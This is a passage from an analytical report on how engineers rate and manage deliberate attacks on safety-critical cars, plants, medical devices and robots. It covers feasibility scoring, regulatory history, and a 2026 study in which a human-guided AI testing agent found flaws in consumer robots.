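The standard does not prescribe one way to rate feasibility. The most detailed of its three examples, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for what an attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack. The table uses the standard's example points, as Breier and Hou reproduce them. It scores the robot first when an expert would need several months to work out its undocumented commands, and again after someone publishes a program that sends them.

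| What the attacker needs | Points available | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 4 |
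| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **4** |
| **Feasibility** | 25 or more very low, 20–24 low, 14–19 medium, 0–13 high | **Very low** | **High** |
| **Risk value (severe impact)** | | **2** | **5** |

The robot has the same hardware, software and settings in both columns. With a risk value of 2, the maker might reasonably have retained the risk and shipped the robot. After publication, the risk value rises to 5, and the robots are already in customers' warehouses. AI tools that do part of an expert's work can lower the points for time and expertise even if nobody publishes anything.

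Making the robot harder to reach would not be enough to lower the rating. Even difficult access adds only 10 points, and any total up to 13 counts as high feasibility. If a layman can run the program within a day on an ordinary laptop, the rating stays high even when the attacker has to slip into a guarded building. Authentication would help more, because the published program would stop working and the next attacker would have to find a new flaw.

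The first column also depends heavily on the estimate of how long the expert would need. If it were three weeks instead of several months, the score for time would be 4 points instead of 17. The total would then be 17, which would make the feasibility medium and the risk value 4. Three weeks may well be the better estimate, since the robot has no authentication to defeat.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity when they scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer skip a check on its software. The attack scores 27 for the first person to develop it, which makes its feasibility very low. When someone repeats it, the score is 21 for a stranger with little access to the car, 15 for a workshop employee and 11 for an owner. The same attack on the same part can therefore receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on which attacker the team has in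 mind. Breier and Hou report that engineers in the industry had already complained that the approach gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand the access factor very differently.

A simpler approach in the standard rates an attack only by where the attacker has to be. An attack over a long-distance network rates high, one from nearby medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. The robot's Bluetooth channel would rate medium both before and after publication. This is more consistent, but it doesn't take the exploit into account. It also gives every physical attack the lowest rating, whether the attacker has to defeat a tested security chip or only plug a cable into a port that someone forgot to close. Service access of that kind matters in practice. In seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined,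 the attackers used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Only four included an attack on the cryptography.

Breier and Hou propose rating hardware attacks from the start as if someone had already worked out how to do them, unless tests show otherwise. They point out that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives methods time to spread. Smart card certifiers already rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. For the warehouse robot, the proposal would give a risk value of 5 before the first sale. The drawback is that many attacks nobody ever develops would also receive a high rating. To limit this, Breier and Hou would require tests mainly where an attack could do major or severe harm and either spreads beyond one unit or defeats a check that other protections depend on.

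They also give a more exact form of the old objection that anyone who can reach a car could simply cut its brake lines. One attack makes another irrelevant only if it can cause all the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. An intruder in the warehouse could injure someone with a forklift truck, but that takes more access than a Bluetooth connection from the car park, and the intruder could not leave before anyone was hurt.

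### Security levels describe an opponent

Plant engineers often choose one of the four security levels in IEC 62443 as the target for a whole part of the network, instead of scoring every attack. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 against attackers with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and strong motivation. Engineers can choose a different level for each of seven areas of protection, so a group of controllers might need level 3 for checking who logs in but only level 1 for keeping data confidential.

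A security level describes the attackers a system should resist and, unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), does not specify a failure rate. To convert between the two, engineers would have to know how often such attackers try and how often they succeed. *Cyber-security meets functional safety*, by the risk consultancy Risktec, calls security levels much more subjective than SILs and warns that choosing too high a level for a hypothetical threat can make a system overdesigned and costly.

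The two scales can still be used together. *Integrated Funcional Safety and Cybersecurity. Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems* (Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik, 2019) proposes determining the SIL of a safety function, then checking it against the security level of the network the function belongs to. This treats adequate security as a condition for trusting the SIL, without converting security into a failure rate.

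Some researchers include attacks in safety calculations. In layer of protection analysis, a common method in process plants, engineers multiply the failure probabilities of protection layers they assume are independent. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, point out that this assumption fails when a data link connects the control system to the safety system. An attacker who takes over the control system can then use the link to reach the safety system, which accepts the control system's messages as genuine.

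A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the control system lets a reactor overheat once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one demand in 100. That gives one accident in 1,000 years. Now suppose an intruder takes over the control system once in 50 years, gets from there into the safety system half the time and then causes an accident. That adds one accident in 100 years, for a total of about one in 91 years. Making the safety system ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about one in 99 years. Removing the link between the two systems would help far more. The method of Tantawy and colleagues lets engineers compare such options, but the result is only as reliable as the estimated attack rate, which few plants have data to support.

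### Starting from the unsafe action

In 2013, William Young and Nancy Leveson, one of the investigators of the Therac-25 accidents, proposed STPA-Sec, a method that does not need an attack rate. It extends Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers treat an accident as a loss of control over a process and not only as a chain of failures. They list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too early or too late. They look for causes only after that, and in STPA-Sec these include deliberate ones.

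For the warehouse robot, one unsafe control action is failing to brake when a person is in its path. The cause could be dust on the scanner, a technician who types the wrong zone size, or an attacker who changes the zone size over Bluetooth. The team can guard against the last two causes by limiting the robot to a slow walking pace when anyone is within two metres. This works if a separate controller with its own sensor enforces the limit and nobody can change it by radio. The team can justify the limit without estimating how likely an attack is.

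Zhou and colleagues used an analysis of this kind to plan their attacks. Their table of dangerous situations includes accelerating when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap is below a limit of two to three seconds. Their code watched for these situations and then gave the unsafe command, so the attack relied on a table meant for preventing accidents. The altered commands stayed within OpenPilot's fixed limits, such as a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so those limits could not stop them. Because the same acceleration is harmless on an empty road, a safety check has to take the situation into account to catch the attack. Zhou and colleagues recommend placing automatic checks just before commands reach the brakes, steering and engine.

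STPA-Sec does not rank causes by how easily an attacker could produce them, so a team with a limited budget still needs something like a TARA to decide what to fix first. It also depends on the losses the team lists at the start. If the team lists only injuries, it will not notice that someone could use the robot's camera to spy on the warehouse.

### One analysis or two

Engineers disagree about whether to merge safety and security analysis or keep them separate and coordinate them. In a merged analysis, as *Packt's A unified versus integrated approach* describes it, engineers add malicious events to the usual hazard analysis and produce a single set of requirements. In an example from University of York guidance, a team examined an experimental vehicle with Hazops, a method in which engineers go through a design with prompts such as "too late" or "no data" and ask what could cause each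 deviation. The team added malicious acts to the possible causes.

Merging the safety and security analyses lets the same people see both kinds of cause early, while the design is still cheap to change. Risktec recommends identifying hazards and threats at the same time for this reason. Combining the ratings is harder. The researchers Tuma and Widman, cited by the software company itemis, list among the problems of threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) practice that a car hazard analysis covers only what breaks by itself and cannot model an attacker. Security ratings also need revision whenever someone publishes an exploit, and with a merged document the safety engineers would have to reopen their analysis each time.

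If the analyses stay separate, each team can miss what the other knows. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which safety and security experts compare the hazards in one analysis with the damage scenarios in the other. Some damage scenarios, such as theft of the warehouse robot's camera recordings, have no counterpart in the hazard analysis. A worn brake belongs in the hazard analysis and would not appear in a TARA. Because the cross-check compares lists written by different people, it partly answers Ladkin's complaint that safety engineers may rely on a security assessment nobody has checked for completeness, though it cannot reveal something both teams overlooked.

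A sensible compromise is to search for hazards together and rate them separately. The methods already partly overlap, because engineers take the safety impact in a TARA from the severity scale in ISO 26262. They then have to agree on what counts as severe, which, according to itemis, requires meetings.

There is little evidence that any of these methods finds more problems than the others. Tantawy and colleagues review about thirty earlier proposals for combining safety and security, mostly describing which techniques each one joins and where its inventors tried it. They report no trial in which separate teams analysed the same product with rival methods. The cross-check in *SaSeVAL* usefully shows that two lists together can contain more than one alone, but this would be true of almost any two analyses. A better test would be to give several teams the same robot with known flaws and count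 how many each team finds, or to compare old TARAs with the vulnerabilities that researchers later discovered. Nobody has done this on a large scale, so engineers choose a method mainly on the basis of argument and convenience.

### Doors, patches and stop buttons

Whichever method engineers use, some safety and security requirements will conflict. For example, encrypting a braking command may delay it too much. *TOMSAC* (Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for managing such trade-offs in cars.

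The electric lock on a warehouse door is a familiar example of a conflict between safety and security. In a fire, the lock should release when the power fails so that nobody is trapped, but a burglar can then open the door by cutting the power or setting off the fire alarm. Engineers can reduce the conflict by stating the requirements more precisely. People inside need to get out, and the lock only has to stop people outside from getting in. A mechanical handle on the inside can open the door even when the outside stays locked. Firefighters still need a way in, so the building's owner may have to give them a key or code and keep it from everyone else.

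Safety and security are harder to reconcile when software needs updating, because security engineers want to repair a known vulnerability quickly, while safety engineers want to test any change that could affect a safety function. Sembera's *ISO/SAE 21434*, a paper for the security company Trend Micro based on a draft of the standard, explains why workshops put off updating cars. The software in a car's many computers has to work together, so changing the version on one means testing them all. An update could take up to 20 hours, and a failed one could leave a computer unusable. Industrial control equipment is expected to last 10 to 20 years, according to Kosmowski and colleagues, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers, so it will need many more updates during its life.

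Designers can reduce this conflict by keeping the safety functions on a small, separate controller. If the warehouse robot's Bluetooth software cannot affect its braking, the maker can repair that software without recertifying the brakes. For robots already in use, the maker can recommend switching off Bluetooth while it tests the repair, much as Sprint closed the Jeeps' open port before most owners had installed the update.

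An emergency stop button has no password, because anyone who sees a colleague trapped under a robot must be able to press it. Only people inside the building can misuse it. If the maker adds a remote control that stops robots by radio, someone outside may be able to halt the whole fleet. The maker can have each robot check that the signal comes from a genuine remote control without checking who is holding it, so every worker can still use it. But a robot that depends on a radio stop must also stop when it loses contact, and an attacker can cause that by jamming the radio, without faking the remote control's signal. In a warehouse, the maker might accept this risk, since a halted robot costs money but seldom hurts anyone. A robot lifting a patient out of bed can't just stop halfway, so its designers have to give it a safe way to lower the patient first.

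## What sped the change up, and what slowed it down?

In cars, industrial plants and medical devices, more than ten years passed between the first public proof that an attacker could do physical harm and a standard that required engineers to plan for such attacks. The table gives the year of each step and, in brackets, the number of years since that proof.

| Step | Cars | Plants and power grids | Medical devices |
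|---|---|---|---|
| First public proof | 2010 | 2000 | 2008 |
| First recall or similar action | 2015 (5) | None found | 2015 (7) |
| First guidance | 2016 (6) | 2010 (10) | 2014 (6) |
| First full standard | 2021 (11) | 2016 (16) | 2021 (13) |
| First binding law | 2022 (12) | 2007 (7) | 2023 (15) |

The first row gives the earliest published demonstration or known attack in each field: the university work on the Chevrolet Impala for cars, the sewage spills in Maroochy Shire for industrial systems, and the defibrillator study for medical devices. For cars, the next step is the Jeep recall, which Design News' *Jeep Hack Sparks Massive Recall from Chrysler* calls the first for a cyber vulnerability. For medical devices, it is the FDA's advice, which was not an order, to stop using the Symbiq pump. Counting only formal recalls would move the medical device date to 2017, when Abbott corrected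 its pacemakers.

"Guidance" means the first document in each field that recommended analysing deliberate attacks as a safety problem. These are SAE J3061 for cars, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for industrial systems and the FDA's 2014 guidance for medical devices. A "full standard" means the first standard in each field that required engineers to deal with attacks. These are ISO/SAE 21434 for cars, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 for industrial systems and IEC 81001-5-1, which covers the security of health software throughout its life. The last row gives the year a law began to apply. For cars, this is the year UN Regulation 155 took effect for new models in the EU.

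The wait for a plant standard depends heavily on the starting point. If we count from Stuxnet in 2010 instead of Maroochy, it falls from 16 years to 6, the shortest of the three.

Plant security law was less important than its early date suggests. In 2007 the United States required high-risk chemical plants to protect their control systems against sabotage, and mandatory rules for the power grid followed in 2008. The chemical rules grew out of fear of terrorism after 11 September 2001, and the grid rules out of a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout. Neither set of rules led the committee behind IEC 61508 to make security analysis compulsory in 2010. Congress let the chemical rules lapse in July 2023.

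### Would publicity have fixed the Impala?

The Impala and the Jeep appear to be a good test of whether publicity sped up fixes. An attacker could break into either car's systems over the phone network and disable the brakes. The university teams did not name the Impala, and GM took almost five years to protect its cars, whereas Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeep within days after Miller and Valasek named it.

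But the Jeep's corrected software existed before WIRED's article made the hack famous. FCA US says a company committee approved free updates for all affected owners on 14 July 2015, a week before the article was published. The company may have hurried because it expected publicity from Miller and Valasek's planned talk at a security conference in August. After the article, the company made the free update a safety recall, with regular progress reports to NHTSA.

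The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to publicity. Fiat Chrysler had known of the flaw for eighteen months and had already corrected it in new cars, whereas GM had no established way of responding in 2010. Both companies asked a phone carrier to block the attack. Sprint's block worked for Fiat Chrysler, but Verizon's sometimes failed for GM. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reported that Fiat Chrysler was also in trouble with the US Department of Transportation over 23 earlier recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. The company therefore had good reason not to fight NHTSA over another recall. Days after the Jeep recall, it accepted a $105 million penalty over its handling of recalls.

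Savage, who led the San Diego team, told WIRED that publishing the Impala attack in 2010 might have done more harm than good. Even a partial account could have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM could not protect drivers. "This was so damn new to everybody," he said of the regulators, carmakers and suppliers. He had changed his approach by 2015, when his team hacked cars through a gadget that insurers ask drivers to plug in and named every company whose flaws it had used. He thought carmakers now lacked "resources and will", but could no longer plead ignorance.

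His argument fits both cases. Publicity works best on a company that already knows how to make and deliver a repair. It probably got the Jeep's owners a repair months sooner. Publicity in 2010 might have made GM start building that ability earlier, but GM would still have needed time to build it. NHTSA had also known about the Impala since 2010, so private knowledge was not enough to make the regulator act.

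### Harm without reform, and reform without harm

Harm from attacks does not seem to explain which industries changed first or most thoroughly. Industrial plants were attacked in 2000, 2010, 2015 and 2017, yet the draft third edition of IEC 61508 still leaves most of security to other documents. Carmakers and medical device makers came under binding law although nobody was known to have been hurt by an attack on their products.

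One reason for the slow change is that little news of attacks on plants reaches other owners. The public never learned for certain who owned the Saudi refinery, and a manager elsewhere could assume that the victim had been careless or unlucky. *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’* (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017) describes the same problem with ordinary flaws. Hired testers find a weakness in a component at one company and suggest reporting it to the manufacturer, but the company declines. A few weeks later, they find the same weakness at another company. Dozens of owners may be exposed because none was willing to report it.

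In medicine, a regulator's response can be only loosely related to the number of deaths. Leverett and colleagues call the FDA's action on the Symbiq pump striking, because accidents with infusion pumps had killed many patients without leading to recalls. They give the example of a pump sold in two variants with the same model number, where the keys for raising and lowering the dose were 2 and 0 on one variant and 5 and 0 on the other. As far as they could tell, the FDA had never recalled an infusion pump because its controls were confusing.

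Regulators seem more alarmed by a possible attacker than by a confusing keypad, but their alarm can be limited to particular devices. Researchers had found similar security problems in at least 300 other devices, and according to Leverett and colleagues, the FDA was unwilling to investigate how many more were vulnerable.

### What a regulator can withhold

Of the three main legal tools, only a recall applies to products already in use. But a regulator can't require a recall until somebody finds a specific flaw, so NHTSA can't recall a car just because its maker has no security team.

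Cars need type approval before they can be sold, and Regulation 155 made this requirement unusually powerful by extending it to old designs still in production. Kaufmann (2024), in *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models*, reports that Audi, Renault and Smart planned to drop older models, as Volkswagen and Porsche did, while Mercedes-Benz said the rules had no effect on its range. The cost of compliance therefore fell mostly on companies that still sold cars with old electronics.

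Even this power applies only within a regulator's own territory. The EU accounted for only a third of Porsche's Macan sales, according to The Gentleman Racer's *Porsche Phasing Out Macan & 718 Boxster/Cayman* (2024), and Porsche kept selling the model elsewhere.

Refusing an application is easier for the FDA than a recall, because the agency doesn't have to prove that the device is dangerous. It can refuse an application just because the bill of materials is missing. But it needs staff to read the applications. Schwartz (2023), in *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program*, wrote that the FDA's device centre had more than doubled its dedicated cybersecurity staff in three years. In Europe, Leverett and colleagues found in 2017 that a typical medical device regulator employed no engineers.

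Binding rules can also backfire. The US grid rules applied to "critical" equipment, which included any power station able to start up while the rest of the grid was down. Such stations usually need an auxiliary diesel generator. Leverett and colleagues report that operators could not pass the cost of compliance on to customers, so some plant managers removed the generators to escape the rules. This made the grid harder to restart after any blackout.

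A milder danger is that companies do only the minimum. Chris Clark of the software company Synopsys, quoted in *The Rise of Automotive Cybersecurity* (Armerding, 2021), said that if a government listed specific requirements, "everybody in the industry would do those things and nothing more". Regulation 155 partly avoids this by judging a company's processes, but that makes compliance harder to check.

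### What did insecurity cost?

Nobody seems to know what the Jeep recall cost. The consultancy McKinsey put the potential cost of a 2015 recall of about 1.4 million cars at almost $600 million, without showing its calculation. The anonymous blog Borepatch (2015) estimated about $20 million, assuming $15 per car to buy, load and post a USB drive. McKinsey's figure is roughly $430 per car, which is hard to explain for a posted USB drive unless it includes costs such as dealers' labour, legal fees and lost sales. Borepatch's estimate leaves out engineers' time and all other costs.

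Insurance Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Recall Highlights Cyber Risks of Connected Cars, Telematics* (2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler's US shares closed 2.5% lower, though one day's price also reflects other news. Ed Skoudis, a security expert quoted there, called the recall "a shot across the bow" of other makers of connected products. That warning may matter more than the fall in share price, since fear of a large bill could be enough to make a competitor act.

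The short-seller Muddy Waters linked St Jude's poor security to its share price more directly. The company had left known risks unresolved since 2014, but corrected software for its bedside transmitters came less than five months after Muddy Waters published its report. The FDA was also investigating during those months, and Abbott was buying the company, so the fall in the share price was one of several pressures.

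Lawsuits over injuries have had little visible effect. Leverett and colleagues explain that under European product liability law, a hacker's involvement does not excuse a manufacturer whose design allowed a foreseeable attack. Once someone has published a tool for finding a type of flaw, a company can hardly call it unforeseeable. But the injured person still has to show that an attack caused the harm, and without known victims, nobody can bring a lawsuit.

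Fraud law may matter more in medicine. The law firm Skadden (2023) noted that failing to meet the new device requirements is a prohibited act, and suggested that this could support claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the US government recover money from companies that deceive it. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle such a case over security weaknesses in machines it had sold to federal agencies. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

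Insurers did not demand better security the way they once did with burglar alarms. Leverett and colleagues say that insurers lacked technical information about most customers and could not afford to test each one. Insurers also faced the risk that one attack could hit many customers at once.

### Old products and other people's code

Phone makers typically supply security updates for two or three years, McKinsey notes, while cars stay in service for a decade or more. In 2017, Leverett and colleagues asked who would repair the software of a car sold in 2020 and still on the road in 2050. Carmakers test changes on a "lab car", a rig containing all of a model's computers, and they prefer to rebuild these rigs for new models. Each costs at least $50,000, so keeping 300 would tie up about $15 million, which a large carmaker could afford. For most of this period, nobody required carmakers to keep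 the rigs or the engineers who understood the old code, and this was a more serious obstacle than the cost.

Remote updates save a lot of time. GM sent its correction to millions of cars in a few months. FCA US told NHTSA that 20% of the cars, about 282,000, still did not count as remedied a year after the Jeep recall, which depended on owners and dealers. Leverett and colleagues add that when remote updates cut the cost of a repair from billions to millions, it makes sense for regulators to require repairs for smaller hazards too.

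Approval and testing add delay even when a product can accept new software. Abbott updated its bedside transmitters in January 2017, but the FDA didn't approve the corrected pacemaker firmware until that August. Abbott must have spent some of those seven months writing and testing the firmware, but the public dates don't show how many.

A carmaker may be unable to repair code that a supplier owns. McKinsey found that supply contracts often prevented carmakers from testing the security of a whole vehicle. Leverett and colleagues describe parts whose supplier would neither promise long-term maintenance nor hand over the source code, and call them black boxes that nobody can maintain. Regulation 155 does not bind suppliers directly, but *Engineering data-driven solutions for future mobility* (2022) predicts that carmakers will pass the pressure on to them.

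### Two professions, and no numbers to share

According to Leverett and colleagues, until a few years before 2017 no car company executive knew that the firm needed to hire a cryptographer. A large maker of power equipment might have had three or four security specialists among 10,000 engineers. With so few, a safety team could easily finish a design without meeting one.

Carmakers have been slower to document security than safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020), published ten years after the first Impala paper, describes safety cases as common practice in the car industry and the equivalent for security as only then emerging. In a Ponemon Institute survey cited in *Automotive Cybersecurity* (2019), 84% of professionals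 at carmakers and suppliers worried that security practice was not keeping up with technology.

Safety engineers also had little data on how large a problem attacks were. Car safety improved over fifty years partly because insurers, road authorities and manufacturers could study detailed accident data. Leverett and colleagues found almost no comparable data on attacks in Europe, where breach reports usually went to a national security agency that had no duty to pass them to safety regulators. An engineer who wanted money for security had to argue from a few demonstrated attacks, against colleagues who had failure rates for other hazards.

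### Permission to look

Researchers who found flaws also risked a lawsuit. Since 1998, US copyright law has generally prohibited breaking a digital lock that protects software, even on a device the researcher owns. In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exceptions every three years, allowed good-faith security research on cars, implanted medical devices and consumer products. GM and other vehicle makers had opposed the exception. It took effect for these products a year later, to give safety regulators time to prepare, and the 2018 renewal extended it to other kinds of device.

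In June 2013, Volkswagen persuaded Britain's High Court to stop three academics from publishing a paper on the weak cryptography in a chip meant to prevent car theft. The paper appeared in August 2015, after the parties agreed to remove one sentence.

It is hard to say how much such threats slowed the change. The defibrillator, Impala, insulin pump and Jeep demonstrations all took place before the US exception came into force, so the law did not stop the most important work. But those researchers had established reputations or the backing of a university or employer. If a student decided not to open up an infusion pump after talking to a lawyer, there would be no record of it.

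### Focusing events

In 1984, John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes a problem onto a government's agenda. He argued that policy changes when people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has already worked out a solution, and the politics are favourable. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition by Thomas Birkland, in which a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

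The Jeep hack met the last condition, but the Impala hack did not. NHTSA received Miller and Valasek's report on the Jeep one day before the public read about it, whereas the agency knew about the Impala hack for five years while the public did not. Triton also fell short, although it was a more serious attack. The refinery's owner went unnamed for more than a year, the public saw nothing happen, and there was no injured group to demand action.

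Kingdon's second condition helps explain why guidance for cars came so soon after the Jeep recall. SAE's committee could publish J3061 in January 2016 because it had started work on it before the recall and could borrow the structure of ISO 26262.

The theory explains laws less well. Congress broke a long deadlock to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but it passed nothing on car hacking after the Jeep hack. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings also attract great attention and seldom change policy, and that nobody can know in advance how powerful an event will be. This makes the theory hard to refute, because an event that changes nothing can always count as one that failed to focus attention.

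The binding rules came instead from slower work. A UN forum that agrees technical rules for vehicles wrote Regulation 155. In a 2018 plan, the FDA asked for stronger powers over device security, and Congress granted them more than four years later in a spending law, in a month with no well-known hack. This better fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which finds that single events rarely create an opportunity for change and that experience has to build up first. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, since many laws only add money to existing programmes.

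The theory of focusing events also grew out of studies of earthquakes, hurricanes and spills, which nobody plans. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how advocates of a policy use stories to give such events meaning. More unusually, Miller and Valasek created the event themselves, choosing the car, the road and the journalist.

### Fields that did not change

This comparison covers cars, industrial plants and medical devices because their safety engineering changed. Studying only fields that changed makes their common features look like causes, even if fields that never changed had the same features. A fair test would also include products for which a demonstrated attack led to no change, but those cases are harder to find because fewer people write about them.

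Some attacks have been visible. In October 2016, attackers took over large numbers of internet-connected cameras for the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and some of the cameras could not be repaired. Car theft is a more informative example. Leverett and colleagues wrote in 2017 that thieves were already using electronic tools against keyless entry systems. Research on the problem had been published too, but owners and their insurers bore most of the loss, rather than the carmaker. Harm and publicity may do little when the company that could fix a flaw doesn't pay for the damage.

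The best available comparison is between the EU and US car markets. The same manufacturers sell in both, and engineers in both places read about the same Jeep hack. A carmaker that hasn't planned for attackers can lose the right to sell a model in the EU, but not in the United States. Publicity was much the same, so it can't explain this difference.

### How the causes rank

Regulators' power to stop sales ranks first among the things that sped the change up. Companies dropped models and rewrote applications on dates set by regulators, and nothing else plausibly explains that timing. This justifies high confidence that the power changes what companies do, but only moderate confidence that it makes products harder to attack, because nobody has measured the products' security before and after those dates.

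The next factor is the ability to make and deliver a repair, which also deserves high confidence but has a narrower effect. It determines how long a known flaw stays unfixed and has little bearing on when a standard or law appears. Long product lives and supplier-owned code are part of this factor because they matter mainly by making repairs harder.

Public demonstrations that name a product rank third, with moderate confidence. They came before every recall and law on cars and medical devices, and the timing of the Jeep demonstration is persuasive. But each one coincided with another possible cause, such as a regulator already angry with the company.

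The separation between the safety and security professions and the lack of statistics on attacks probably caused much of the delay in the first decade. Confidence in this explanation is low to moderate, because people in the industry consistently describe these obstacles but nobody has measured their effect.

Actual harm ranks lower than most people would expect. The industrial plants support that ranking, but three fields are too few to settle it, and an attack that killed many people in public might well have brought about the whole change at once. Money ranks last because evidence is lacking. Estimates of the cost of the best-known recall differ by a factor of thirty, so money could deserve a much higher place.

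## How well are robots on sale today protected against attackers?

Many robots on sale in 2026 lack protections that have long been standard on personal computers. Researchers keep finding robots that obey commands without checking who sent them, share one secret key across a whole product line, or install new software without checking that it came from the maker. Researchers first warned about such flaws about ten years ago. Some makers have since started paying for reports of flaws, while others still refuse to read them.

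### Warnings from 2015 to 2019

In 2015, Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked the Raven II, a research robot for telesurgery, in which a surgeon operates from a distance over a network. One of them was Tadayoshi Kohno, who had also worked on the defibrillator and Impala studies. While volunteers used the robot to move small blocks, the researchers delayed, altered or replaced their commands. The robot's movements became jerky, and the researchers could take over completely. As a safety measure, the robot stopped itself when it received a command to move too fast or too far, so an attacker could make an operation impossible by sending such commands repeatedly. The Raven II was not being used on patients, and the team thought that encryption and authentication would prevent many of the attacks at low cost.

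Two years later, Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro examined the controller of an ABB industrial robot arm. They found that an intruder on the controller's network could make the arm slightly inaccurate, so that a factory would produce faulty parts without noticing. The intruder could also make the operator's screen show that the motors were off when they were on. The second attack is more dangerous, because a worker who trusts the screen may step within reach of the arm.

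Also in 2017, the security company IOActive tested more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of the six companies IOActive contacted replied, that two of those four promised fixes but never delivered them, and that one vulnerability stayed open for more than a year before the maker fixed it. In 2018, IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with trial ransomware that stopped them working and disabled the factory reset.

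*Robot hazards: from safety to security* (2018), by Laura Alzola Kirschgens, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, concluded that robot manufacturers had concentrated on preventing accidents and now had to plan for attackers too, because a robot that a stranger can control is not safe. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues presented a public list of robot flaws, partly hoping it would make manufacturers more willing to fix them.

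Robots had therefore had their equivalent of the Impala study by 2017 at the latest, but no equivalent of the Jeep recall followed. Most of the robots in these studies were in laboratories and factories, and few members of the public had any reason to worry about them.

### Three consumer robots and an AI tool

Consumer robots have since become common, and finding their flaws takes less skill. In March 2026, Alias Robotics and IOActive published a test of three: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI*, 2026). They used CAI, an AI agent made by Alias Robotics that looks for weaknesses and writes programs to test them. They gave CAI each robot's product name but no technical documents or earlier research. It helped them find 38 vulnerabilities, and they rated 16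 of these critical and 14 high.

| Robot | Vulnerabilities | What the team confirmed | Possible harm it did not demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | Full control of one mower, and the ability to send commands to 267 | Driving a stranger's mower |
| Exoskeleton | 12 | Access to owners' personal data, and a Bluetooth link open to anyone nearby | Reversing the motors while someone wears it |
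| Window cleaner | 17 | Control of its motors and water spray without permission | Switching off the suction while it clings to a window |

The lawnmower result is the most worrying for fleet operators. The mower's maintenance service required no password, and the team used it to find login details that were the same in every Hookii mower. These details led to the company's server, which still had its factory password and listed 267 connected robots. A buyer who had set up their own mower perfectly could therefore still have been exposed through someone else's. The mowers also sent their locations to the company unencrypted every 30 seconds, and the tested one had stored a detailed three-dimensional map of its owner's property.

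The physical risks are less certain. The team read code suggesting that an attacker could reverse the exoskeleton's motors, but did not confirm this on a device. It ran the window cleaner's motors without permission, so switching off the suction is a small further step, but it did not report making a robot fall from a window. IOActive writes that attackers can control the exoskeleton from 70 metres away, but the study gives 70 metres as the maximum range of the window cleaner's radio module, based on a data sheet.

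The severity ratings don't account for physical safety, because the team assigned them using CVSS, a general scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. IOActive helped develop an alternative for robots in 2018 for this reason. A "critical" flaw may give a stranger complete control of a window-cleaning robot without making an injury likely, while a flaw with a lower score could be more dangerous in a heavy robot.

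### How much did the AI tool change?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that CAI found the 38 vulnerabilities nearly five times as fast as human experts would have, taking about seven hours in total compared with 33 hours of effective human work. They add that the human work would require several specialists, so it would cost more in salaries than 33 hours suggests. They also write that finding these vulnerabilities would previously have required months of specialised research, which implies a much larger difference in speed than their own estimate.

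Even that comparison is rough. The times are approximate, and the team did not measure them under controlled conditions. An independent team without CAI examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. People also guided CAI throughout and stepped in for safety reasons when its tests reached the makers' servers. The study shows that specialists with an AI agent can find serious flaws in an afternoon. It describes such attacks as open to anyone with access to the tools, but no beginner took part, so it does not show that one could do the same.

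The companies also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Alias Robotics sells protection for robots, IOActive sells security tests, and the study recommends AI-based defences and tests of the kind they might supply. The flaws are still real, and an open maintenance service on a mower is plainly a flaw. But the companies' interest is a reason to give more weight to the list of flaws than to the claim that the tool has transformed the field.

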